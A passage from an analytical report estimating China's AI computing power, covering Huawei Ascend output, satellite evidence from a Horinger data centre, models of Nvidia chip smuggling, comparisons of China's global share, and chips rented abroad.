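| LPDDR-type memory, probably from CXMT | 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Remaining foreign stock, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC | 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80 per cent of the 13 million foreign memory stacks, or 10.4 million. Production in late 2024 and 2025 consumed about 7.6 million, including packaging losses. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 910Cs, and smuggled memory would be enough for another 150,000. If Huawei received only 70 per cent, the remaining stock would be enough for 150,000 chips instead of 280,000.

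The amount of smuggled memory is the least certain part of the estimate. Epoch AI infers it from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative. About 230,000 of the 1.5 million chips depend on this memory.

The supply of Chinese HBM is also uncertain. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year*, reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the supplier. Even if CXMT expands quickly, wafers started after July would add nothing to the 2026 total, because Epoch AI assumes five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing a chip.

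The overall total has some outside support. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, and IDC counted 572,000 in the first half. To reach 1.5 million, Huawei would need to ship over 900,000 in the second half, a steep increase.

In 2025, SemiAnalysis forecast that Huawei would make fewer than one million Ascend chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. That now looks too low, mainly because SemiAnalysis dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for large-scale inference, and Huawei built half its chips with it. SemiAnalysis's forecast of 250,000 to 300,000 chips from Chinese HBM is close to Epoch AI's 240,000.

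Supply, rather than demand, limits Huawei's AI chip sales. Shilov (2026) reports that the company has put off selling its AI chips abroad because demand in China exceeds supply, and Peddie (2026) reports that Huawei has admitted supply can't keep up. According to TechNode (2026), DeepSeek plans to use at least 160,000 950DTs for inference at a new site in Inner Mongolia, on a schedule that depends on Huawei's production. That order equals half of Epoch AI's estimate of 950DT output for 2026.

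Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026, equal to 23 million H100e. Huawei's 880,000 H100e would be just under 4 per cent of that, or at most 6 per cent at the extremes of Epoch AI's intervals. Huawei's share of memory bandwidth would be between 5 and 6 per cent. The 1.5 million Ascends together would have about two-thirds of the bandwidth of China's H20s.

Neither measure includes the links between chips, where Huawei is more competitive. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 910Cs at full speed, compared with 72 chips in an Nvidia rack, though each link is less than half as fast as Nvidia's. Connecting more chips leaves each one more memory for conversations, as it does in Nvidia's racks. But Epoch AI considers Huawei's software much less mature than Nvidia's, and expects the Ascends to perform below their H100-equivalent figures in practice.

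Once the foreign stock is gone, most of the 910C production in the table will end. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could produce about one million H100e a year by 2028 using only Chinese HBM and excluding chips like the 950PR. That would be roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's output, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's.

### A check from satellite images

All of these estimates start from chip supply. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) instead looked for buildings where the chips could be running. They used satellite images of a Huawei campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, to estimate how much heat its buildings could remove, based on the type, size and number of cooling units. From this they calculated that four buildings could supply 286 megawatts to computing equipment.

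Three of the four buildings were running by August 2026. Signs of activity included water vapour above a cooling tower and coloured streaks where fans were turning. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) assumes that the racks are about 76 per cent full, the reported rate for the surrounding area, which implies that the three buildings are using 170 megawatts.

Cottier and Bye estimate that the Horinger site holds about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs. Together these equal 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much capacity. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-centre hubs and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

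The images show cooling equipment rather than chips, so Cottier and Bye inferred which chips the buildings contain from Epoch AI's own estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming a four-month delay between sale and use. The study is therefore only a partial check on those estimates. It confirms that Huawei has powered space for about 11 per cent of the 910Cs it is thought to have sold, but it would not reveal an error in the estimated split between chip models.

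Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes one of the two larger sites, which ByteDance may be using. The site's estimated capacity of 123,000 H100e would equal about 160,000 910Cs. Adding Horinger brings the total to about 265,000, nearly 30 per cent of the 907,000 that Epoch AI estimates Huawei had sold by March 2026. The rest must be at other sites or not yet in use.

The two sites are further evidence against the Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 chips for all of 2025, since they alone are estimated to hold more than that. They don't rule the figure out, because some of the chips date from other years, and at the low end of the interval Horinger would hold fewer than 50,000.

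### The case for a much larger output

SMIC could make far more Ascend dies than Huawei now uses. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and they call these estimates conservative. They calculate that Huawei could make over five million 910Cs in 2026 if it had memory for every die.

The 950 supports part of this argument. About 140 of its smaller dies fit on a wafer, so the roughly one million 950s in Epoch AI's estimate would need 3,000 to 4,500 wafers a month at yields of 35 to 50 per cent. That is at most a tenth of SMIC's advanced capacity, so the supply of logic dies does not limit production in 2026.

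Five million 910Cs would be much harder to make. At a yield of 50 per cent and with a fifth of packages lost, they would take about 26,000 wafers a month, more than two-fifths of SMIC's 2026 capacity, and SMIC also has to make phone chips. At a yield of 18 per cent, they would take over 70,000 wafers a month, more than SMIC's total capacity. McGuire suspects that SMIC made few or none of the existing 910Bs and 910Cs, because Huawei's 2026 chips are less powerful than the 910C. If he is right, SMIC has little experience of making such large dies in volume.

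Memory is the bigger obstacle. Five million 910Cs would need about 50 million HBM stacks, and Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make two million in 2026. They argue that China could produce tens of millions of stacks with less than half of CXMT's wafer capacity, but CXMT had not yet installed the equipment to convert its production lines. Patel and colleagues also say that in trade talks in 2025, Beijing asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but not on lithography tools or access to TSMC, which suggests that Beijing also sees memory as the bottleneck.

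Huawei could also avoid HBM by making more chips like the 950PR. Five million of those would equal about 2.5 million H100e, or 11 per cent of Nvidia's expected output in 2026. However, their slow memory would make them poor for decode. Five million 910Cs would equal almost four million H100e, about a sixth of Nvidia's output.

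## Estimates of smuggled chips

Smuggled chips appear in Nvidia's accounts as sales to customers outside China. To estimate their number, analysts start from the cases that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered and guess how many chips those cases leave out. The most detailed estimate, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026), gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through the end of 2025, or about a third of China's total computing power. Its 90% interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate covers only hardware physically moved into China, not chips that Chinese companies lawfully rent abroad.

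### Counting diversions

Smuggling a chip takes two steps. Someone outside China diverts it from its legitimate route, then someone passes it to a user in China, usually by selling it. Epoch AI estimates the volume at each step separately. Since both estimates describe the same chips, they should roughly agree.

The diversion estimate begins with a database of allegations from 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up almost 90 per cent of that. In the larger one, US prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro sent $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company, which passed most of it on to China. Epoch AI converts this to 141,000 H100e, although the prosecutors specify only $510 million of servers that reached China.

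The other large case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. According to Bloomberg, it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia had found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The database includes the missing 50,000 chips (111,000 H100e), even though nobody has publicly shown that they are in China.

Epoch AI calls the total of nearly 300,000 H100e "neither a ceiling nor a floor", because courts have not yet tested most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China. It still thinks the true total is almost certainly higher, since journalists and investigators must have missed some smuggling.

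The model corrects for both kinds of error:

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that reached China × accuracy of reports ÷ share of smuggling detected

Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro hardware reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. It puts the accuracy of the reports at about 80 per cent and the share of smuggling detected at about 25 per cent. The midpoints give a rough version of the estimate:

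Chips that reached China: 106,000 + 55,000 + 30,000 from the smaller cases = 191,000 H100e

191,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 = about 610,000 H100e

The full simulation draws from the whole range of each input and gives a somewhat lower median of 530,000, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The detection rate alone can produce almost all of that width. Epoch AI's range for it is 10 to 80 per cent, and putting those two values into the hand calculation gives 1.5 million and 190,000. (A note to the study gives the upper end as 60 per cent, which would raise the lower result to about 255,000.)

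Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI based its estimate partly on the detection rates it cites for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). It argues that the rate should be higher than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes that person's earlier shipments. This is a reasonable argument against a very low rate, but it doesn't help much in choosing between 15 and 50 per cent.

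C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese procurement records from July 2025 to January 2026 and found 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million. It also found 50 diverted shipments, worth $13.4 million, in trade data for 2023 to 2025. Together, these sums are less than half a per cent of the value alleged in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents name explicitly and says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

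Seizures are also small. Malaysia, which introduced permits for shipments of American AI chips in 2025, intercepted a shipment of AI servers worth $12.2 million (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). A shipment of that value would contain only a few hundred chips.

### Counting resales inside China

The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells, then adds an allowance for chips that never pass through a seller of this kind:

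smuggled chips = sellers × chips per seller ÷ share that goes through sellers

In mid-2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to stock the chips. Epoch AI uses ranges of 38 to 150 sellers for 2024 and 204 to 12,000 chips a year per seller. Multiplying the geometric means of these ranges, about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips, gives about 118,000 chips. Epoch AI assumes that 82 per cent of smuggled chips go through such sellers, which raises the total to about 144,000. The simulation tends to give a higher figure, because a few very large sellers can sell more chips than dozens of small ones.

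Epoch AI's range for the number of sellers is wider for 2025, at 20 to 200, because fewer reporters counted them that year. It also allows for the possibility of much larger sellers between April and July, when the US government was blocking H20 sales to China. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of restricted chips entered China in those months, almost $400 million worth through a single reseller.

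This side of the model gives a median of 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. It looks less reliable than the diversion side. The assumed sales per seller vary by a factor of almost 60, and the reporters spoke to only 25 of the distributors and 11 of the shops. Sellers also have reason to exaggerate their stock, and several may be offering the same chips.

### Combining the two

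Epoch AI combines its two estimates by repeatedly drawing a value from each and averaging them, with more weight on diversion. A weighted average of the medians, 530,000 and 700,000, would be less than 615,000. The published median is 660,000 because both distributions have long upper tails, and averaging random draws from such distributions raises the median. Part of the published figure therefore results from how Epoch AI combined the estimates, and a figure about a tenth lower would be just as defensible.

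Averaging also narrows the interval, because a high draw from one side is often paired with a low draw from the other. This is appropriate if the two sides' errors are unrelated, but the sides share some evidence. Five small cases appear in both databases, and Epoch AI says the chips in the Financial Times report may overlap with those in the Supermicro case. The true uncertainty is probably wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million, especially at the lower end, where the combined figure is higher than either side's own.

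### How the other estimates compare

Later estimates build on the one in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. CNAS simulated two smuggling routes, small orders through resellers and large orders through cloud companies that pass on part of what they buy. Its median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 smuggled chips, with a range from 10,000 or 20,000 to several hundred thousand.

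As a check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Listings that gave stock averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. The data also cover stock for sale at one moment, while the 140,000 estimate covers a year, so the similar size of the two figures is only weak support for that estimate.

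ChinaTalk ran a similar simulation for 2025 and added the result to CNAS's figure for 2024. The table compares the annual estimates, using Epoch AI's conversions and its rerun of the CNAS model.

| Estimate | Chips (90% interval) | H100e (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
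| ChinaTalk, 2025 | 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1,289,000) |

Epoch AI's median is about 54 per cent higher than the other estimate in both years when measured in H100e, because Epoch AI assumes that more chips were smuggled and that they were more powerful on average. For 2024, it assumes that 83 per cent were from the Hopper generation, compared with about 67 per cent in the CNAS model, where the rest are older A100s. For 2025, it assumes that about half were Blackwells, each worth roughly 2.5 H100s.

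ChinaTalk estimates that a cumulative 452,000 H100e were smuggled, with an interval of 194,000 to 1.3 million. This total adds 140,000 chips for 2024 to 312,000 H100e for 2025, which treats every chip smuggled in 2024 as equivalent to one H100. Using the mix of chips in the CNAS model would lower the total to about 415,000 H100e.

The three estimates agree within their intervals, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, and Epoch AI based the resale part of its estimate on CNAS's work. All three draw on many of the same news stories.

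ChinaTalk's simulation gave a median of 240,000 H100e for 2025 until the Supermicro indictment became public. ChinaTalk then raised the lower bound on smuggling, which increased the median by 30 per cent to 312,000, although no additional chips had entered China in the meantime. If a model allows properly for undetected smuggling, the discovery of a scheme of that size should mostly move chips from the undetected part of the total to the detected part. The size of the increase suggests that the earlier version allowed for too little undetected smuggling, and that such estimates partly depend on what prosecutors choose to publish.

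Epoch AI's diversion estimate has the same weakness. If the detection rate stays at 25 per cent, each additional 1,000 H100e of allegations adds 3,200 H100e to the estimate. Conversely, if Megaspeed accounted for all its missing chips, the hand calculation above would fall from about 610,000 H100e to 430,000. The Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department confirmed in November that they are investigating the company, so the Megaspeed figure may well change.

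### What trade data can test

Customs records can reveal possible smuggling even when no smuggler is caught, because each international shipment should appear as an export in one country's records and an import in another's. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, applied this mirror-trade test for Epoch AI. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the whole $3.2 billion gap consisted of AI servers, it would equal 140,000 to 210,000 H100e at the prices in Epoch AI's database, or up to a third of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling routes.

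A mismatch between China's import records and another country's export records is weak evidence of smuggling on its own, because importers and exporters follow different rules. China records the country where goods were made, while an exporting country records where it is sending them. If a Malaysian company buys a server from a factory in Taiwan and later ships it to China, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia and China records an import from Taiwan. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) report in the SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags* that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China. The origin rule could produce a gap this large even if every server were a model that anyone may sell to China.

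The rule can distort the comparison for Malaysia in both directions. China records servers assembled in Malaysia as Malaysian even if they travel through Hong Kong or Singapore, but Malaysia may have recorded them as exports to those places. That would create a gap without any smuggling. However, China should record a Taiwanese server smuggled through Malaysia as Taiwanese, so the Malaysian gap would not include it. Import values also usually include freight and insurance, but these add only a few per cent and can't explain a sixfold difference.

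Another problem is that the customs category also covers general-purpose servers. Nanos and colleagues try to separate AI servers from ordinary ones by price. Shipments from Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 per unit. An eight-chip AI server costs about that much and an ordinary server far less, so AI servers must make up most of the value. The average rose sharply in 2026, above even the average for servers going to the United States. The prices are stronger evidence than the mismatch, because the origin rule does not affect them.

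On this basis, Nanos and colleagues estimate that the smuggling trade will be worth $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 per server, that would buy about 220,000 B200s (550,000 H100e). At the prices in Epoch AI's database, it would buy up to about 720,000 H100e. One year of smuggling would then roughly match Epoch AI's median estimate for all compute smuggled through the end of 2025.

The $11 billion may be too high. A server's high price shows that it contains AI chips, but not whether those chips are restricted, and the same statistics may include some of the licensed chips that Nvidia sold to China in 2026 for a total of up to $3.4 billion. H200 server prices in China also tripled, which is hard to reconcile with such a large inflow unless demand grew even faster or supply largely stopped in the autumn.

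SemiAnalysis claims more broadly that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Nanos and colleagues say that Asian suppliers consistently ship more chips than data centres outside China appear to have installed. They don't publish most of the data, so outsiders can't check how much of the difference is due to chips in undisclosed data centres or still in warehouses.

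Power gives only a rough measure of computing capacity. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts and an eight-chip B200 server about 14, so 1.5 gigawatts could run 1.2 million H100s or about 850,000 B200s. This is equivalent to 1.2 to 2.1 million H100e, or less if the 1.5 gigawatts includes cooling. Adding the $11 billion of trade in 2026 to Epoch AI's median through 2025 gives 1.2 to 1.4 million H100e. The two estimates are therefore closer than their headline figures, although SemiAnalysis's is still the higher one.

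Companies in Malaysia are building data centres, so shipments of servers there are not suspicious in themselves. Taiwan's exports of computers to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, more than four times as much as a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. If any of these servers were diverted to China, the gap that Juniewicz found would not include them, because China would record them as Taiwanese. The export totals can't show whether any were diverted.

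In AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026), the server maker Gigabyte said the serial numbers of servers reportedly found in Shanghai matched machines it had shipped to a buyer in Malaysia near the end of 2025. This is good evidence that restricted servers reached China through Malaysia, but it covers only one customer and gives no basis for a national total.

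### Nvidia's response

For years Jensen Huang said he was certain that nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China (CBS News, *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*). On 1 December 2026 he told two congressional committees in a prepared statement that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, and that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted any. According to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on one of the committees, Huang had agreed under oath by the end of the closed interview that some Nvidia chips had been diverted (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*).

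The admission removes most of the doubt about whether smuggling happens, but it doesn't help estimate how many chips are smuggled. Huang said he did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the committee's Republican majority. Nvidia's sales records and site inspections would be a much better basis for an estimate than press reports. Gioino reports that Nvidia told the Financial Times it had voluntarily stopped all sales to Megaspeed in June 2025. If so, any diversion of chips Nvidia sold after that must have involved other customers.

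### Whether unsupported chips are usable

Nvidia does not service smuggled hardware, and according to ChinaTalk, it is unclear how much of this hardware is usable in large clusters. Engineers outside Nvidia may be able to fix many of the faults, but nobody has published failure rates for these machines. Failures probably reduce the total only modestly. If a tenth of the chips had stopped working by the end of 2025, Epoch AI's median would fall from 660,000 to about 594,000 H100e. Changing the assumed detection rate would affect the estimate much more.

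Lack of support should matter less for inference than for training. A large training run needs thousands of chips to work together, whereas an operator can serve a model from one server or a small group, and a breakdown interrupts only the requests running there. A model served from a single server must fit in that server's memory. DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion parameters need 671 gigabytes in 8-bit form, which is slightly too much for a server of eight H100s (640 gigabytes) but fits in a server of eight H200s (1,128 gigabytes). An operator with only one H100 server would have to compress the model further or choose a smaller one.

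Whether the smuggled chips or the H20s provide more capacity also depends on the unit. In H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips is about three times the total for all H20s sold to China. But with the mix of chips that Epoch AI assumes, the smuggled chips' total memory bandwidth is about 2.1 million terabytes per second, about a third of the H20s' 6.0 million. Epoch AI's newer index for agent workloads would put the smuggled chips ahead again. If the 140,000 or so smuggled Blackwells performed as well as B300s, they would equal about 74,000 GB300s, compared with 15,000 to 31,000 for all the H20s at the speeds measured with DeepSeek-R1.

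## Adding the sources together

Published estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power range from about 5 to 18 per cent. Many rely on the same chip counts, and most of the spread comes from which chips each study includes.

### ChinaTalk's total

ChinaTalk has the broadest count. It includes chips inside China and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and puts the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (H100e) around the end of 2025.

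| Source | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal foreign chips | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Huawei accounts for 701,000 of the 904,000 Chinese-made H100e. Nine smaller companies sold almost as many chips as Huawei, 1.2 million compared with 1.25 million, but their chips amount to only 204,000 H100e. Alibaba's T-Head sold the most of the nine, with 470,000 chips that amount to 70,500 H100e. The Chinese-made total is probably slightly low, because the counts for three of the companies stop around June 2025 and ChinaTalk omits several makers that publish no specifications.

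The interval for the total is probably too wide. Its ends match the sums of the four lower ends (1.75 million) and the four upper ends (4.8 million). The true total would be that low or that high only if all four estimates were badly wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, an interval of about 2.2 to 4.0 million would be enough. ChinaTalk is confident only that its total is right to within an order of magnitude, although its separate estimate based on demand was about 2.8 million.

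Epoch AI puts the cumulative computing power of the leading designers' chips at 20 million H100e, so China's 2.8 million would be 14 per cent of the world total. Without the rented chips, China's total falls to 1.8 million H100e, or 9 per cent. This lower total is fairer to compare with other estimates, which also leave out rentals.

### Why other estimates of China's share differ

Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). This figure covers only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips and at first left out smuggled ones. Rented chips don't count towards China's share, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns them to the cloud company that owns them.

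In ChinaTalk's figures, legal imports and Huawei's chips add up to 1.16 million H100e, or 5.8 per cent of a world total of 20 million. Epoch AI's share for the same group of chips was slightly lower, partly because its world total was then about 1 million H100e too high. Epoch AI corrected the error nine days later, according to its *Changelog* (2026).

On 30 April 2026 Epoch AI added smuggled chips to its ownership data. Including its median estimate of 660,000 H100e would raise China's total to about 1.8 million H100e, or 9 per cent of the world total. The world total stays the same because Nvidia's sales already include those chips.

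This matches ChinaTalk's total for chips inside China, partly by coincidence. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips is 208,000 H100e higher than ChinaTalk's, but its total leaves out 204,000 H100e from smaller Chinese makers. The two totals are also not independent, since ChinaTalk took its counts of legal imports and Huawei chips from Epoch AI.

Epoch AI's import data, introduced in October 2026, are a more independent check. They combine customs records with estimates of domestic production to work out where chips end up. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself. The method works because almost all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, as 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

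Customs data show where a chip went, regardless of who owns it. A smuggled server should therefore count towards China if the importer declared it, while a server that ByteDance rents in Malaysia counts towards Malaysia. The import data also run into 2026, when the US share of new computing power rose to 78 per cent. Despite these differences, the 10 per cent from the import data is close to the 9 per cent that Epoch AI's ownership data imply once smuggled chips are included.

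Customs categories include ordinary servers, and the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026) notes that the ones it used for AI hardware may also miss some AI products.

何 reports that China's share is about 18 per cent by number of chips. The average chip in China therefore has about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere.

An older method gives China a larger share of computing power too. The Federal Reserve added up the known AI supercomputers in Epoch AI's data as of July 2025. China had 359 quintillion 16-bit operations per second, equal to about 363,000 H100s, and the United States had 1,401 quintillion. That puts China's share at 18 per cent. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate of roughly 15 per cent, which probably comes from the same kind of data.

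The supercomputer data cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, and the Federal Reserve treats the Chinese figure as a lower bound. China's share can still be too high if the data are less complete for other countries, as they seem to be. The known Chinese supercomputers equal about 20 per cent of the 1.8 million H100e inside China at the end of 2025, while the known American ones equal about 10 per cent of the computing power that had gone to the United States.

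### The official Chinese figure

A reader commenting on ChinaTalk's article wrote that China had 1.59 million petaflops of AI computing power at the end of 2025, citing a speech on the website of the country's National Data Administration. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. The reader did not give the number format, which matters because chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

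If 8-bit: 1,590,000 ÷ 1.979 petaflops per H100 = about 800,000 H100e

If 16-bit: 1,590,000 ÷ 0.99 petaflops per H100 = about 1.6 million H100e

The 16-bit reading is 12 per cent below ChinaTalk's total for chips inside China, which would be close agreement. The 8-bit reading is less than half of ChinaTalk's total and below the 1.16 million H100e of legal imports and Huawei chips alone.

An earlier figure weakly supports the 16-bit reading. According to Tao, data released at a Chinese computing conference put the country's capacity in June 2025 at 788 exaflops (788,000 petaflops), explicitly measured in 16-bit numbers. IDC expected 1,037 exaflops by the end of the year, but the official figure equals 1,590.

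If both official figures are in 16-bit numbers, China added about 810,000 H100e in six months. That is hard to believe, because Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 530,000 H100e in all of 2025. If the later figure is in 8-bit numbers, capacity grew by less than 1 per cent in those six months, which is even less plausible. The two figures probably cover different sets of chips, so the official total only weakly supports ChinaTalk's.

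| Estimate | Date | Chips included | H100e | Share of world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, all sources | end of 2025 | in China and rented abroad | 2.8 million | 14% |
| ChinaTalk, without rentals | end of 2025 | in China | 1.8 million | 9% |
| Epoch AI, ownership | end of 2025 | legal imports and Huawei | about 1.1 million | just over 5% |
| Epoch AI, ownership with smuggling | end of 2025 | the same, plus smuggled chips | about 1.8 million | 9% |
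| Epoch AI, imports | 2022 to mid-2026 | arrivals and domestic output | – | about 10% |
| Federal Reserve | July 2025 | known supercomputers | 363,000 | 18% |
| Official figure | end of 2025 | not stated | 0.8 or 1.6 million | 4% or 8% |

Most of these totals are about a year old. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000 H100e, which alone would raise the amount of computing power inside China by almost half.

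### The same chips by memory bandwidth

All these totals measure arithmetic capacity, which is a poor guide to how fast a chip can generate answers for a few users at a time. The table below instead compares the chips inside China at the end of 2025 by total memory bandwidth. The figures are this report's own calculation, made by multiplying ChinaTalk's chip counts by each chip's nominal bandwidth.

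| Chips | Number | Assumed TB/s per chip | Total bandwidth (million TB/s) | Share of bandwidth | Share of H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal H20s | 1,495,000 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 46% | 12% |
| Other legal imports | 471,000 | 2.6 on average | 1.2 | 9% | 13% |
| Huawei Ascends | 1,250,000 | 1.6 (910B) and 3.2 (910C) | 3.0 | 24% | 39% |
| Other Chinese chips | 1,195,000 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 9% | 11% |
| Smuggled chips | 356,000 | 4.2 on average | 1.5 | 12% | 25% |
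| Total | 4,767,000 | | 12.9 | 100% | 100% |

The legal H20s have the largest share of bandwidth, although Huawei's chips have three times their arithmetic capacity. In total, the chips inside China have the bandwidth of about 3.9 million H100s and the arithmetic capacity of 1.8 million.

The average for other legal imports assumes 2.0 TB/s of memory bandwidth for the A100 and A800. The calculation treats all chips smuggled in 2024 as H100s. For 2025, ChinaTalk's figures of 216,000 smuggled chips totaling 312,000 H100e imply about 64,000 Blackwells at 8 TB/s each, and the calculation counts the rest as H100s. The value for the smaller Chinese makers is a guess.

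The H20s' lead doesn't depend on the 910B's memory bandwidth, which is uncertain. If it were 1.2 or 2.0 TB/s instead of 1.6, Huawei's total would change only to 2.8 or 3.3 million TB/s. The 910B would need about 6.5 TB/s for Huawei to match the H20s, which is more than Nvidia's H200 has.

The mix of smuggled chips matters a little more. The 452,000 H100e would have about 1.4 million TB/s of memory bandwidth if they were all B200s, and 2.2 million if they were all H200s. Epoch AI's higher median estimate, with its own mix of chips, gives 2.1 million. At the upper end of Epoch AI's interval, 1.6 million H100e, that mix would have about 5.1 million TB/s, still less than the H20s. Smuggled chips would have more bandwidth than the H20s only if their number were near that upper end and most of them were H200s.

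Doubling the guess for the smaller Chinese makers would bring the total bandwidth of all Chinese-made chips to 5.4 million TB/s, which is also less than the H20s' total. Assuming higher H20 prices would cut the estimated number of H20s to 1.24 million and their bandwidth to 5.0 million TB/s, still far more than Huawei's.

The H20s' lead over Huawei's chips may not last beyond 2026. If Huawei makes the 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch AI expects this year, they will add about 3.9 million TB/s and bring Huawei's total to 6.9 million. The stock of H20s, which has hardly grown since April 2025, provides 6.0 million.

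More bandwidth also does not necessarily mean more serving capacity. Tests with DeepSeek-R1 and large batches suggest that the H20 stock is equivalent to 380,000 to 770,000 H100s or H800s. Huawei's stock is nominally 701,000 H100e, or about 590,000 if the 910C has 60 per cent of an H100's performance, as DeepSeek's researchers found. Both figures are within the H20 range, so the evidence is too weak to show which stock has more capacity for services with many simultaneous users.

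Neither unit accounts for the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia's links are over ten times faster than the standard connection that Blablová and Rahman describe for the 910C. CloudMatrix narrows that gap, but only for the chips installed in it.

### Computing rented abroad

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a US licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to a subsidiary elsewhere. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance from May 2026 that confirmed this. But a Chinese company could still rent the same chips from a foreign owner and use them over the internet.

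Many Chinese companies have rented chips abroad. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal from December 2025 that gave Tencent access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese cloud company. At 2.5 H100e each, these equal 37,500 H100e. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia, and Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's new capacity in contracts of five to seven years. Carnegie Endowment considered the rentals lawful in May 2026.

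ChinaTalk estimated the total with a simulation. It gave each known project a range of possible sizes, then multiplied the result by an allowance for unreported rentals. The largest uncertainty comes from a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. Other ranges come from tender documents and press reports. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their computing power serves Chinese companies, and none would say. Even less is known about "neoclouds", smaller firms that specialise in renting out AI chips.

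King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a much wider range, from 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The lower figure adds up rentals that journalists have reported. The upper figure starts from all chips sold and removes those that Chinese companies could not be renting:

All leading AI chips sold from 2022 to 2025: about 20 million H100e

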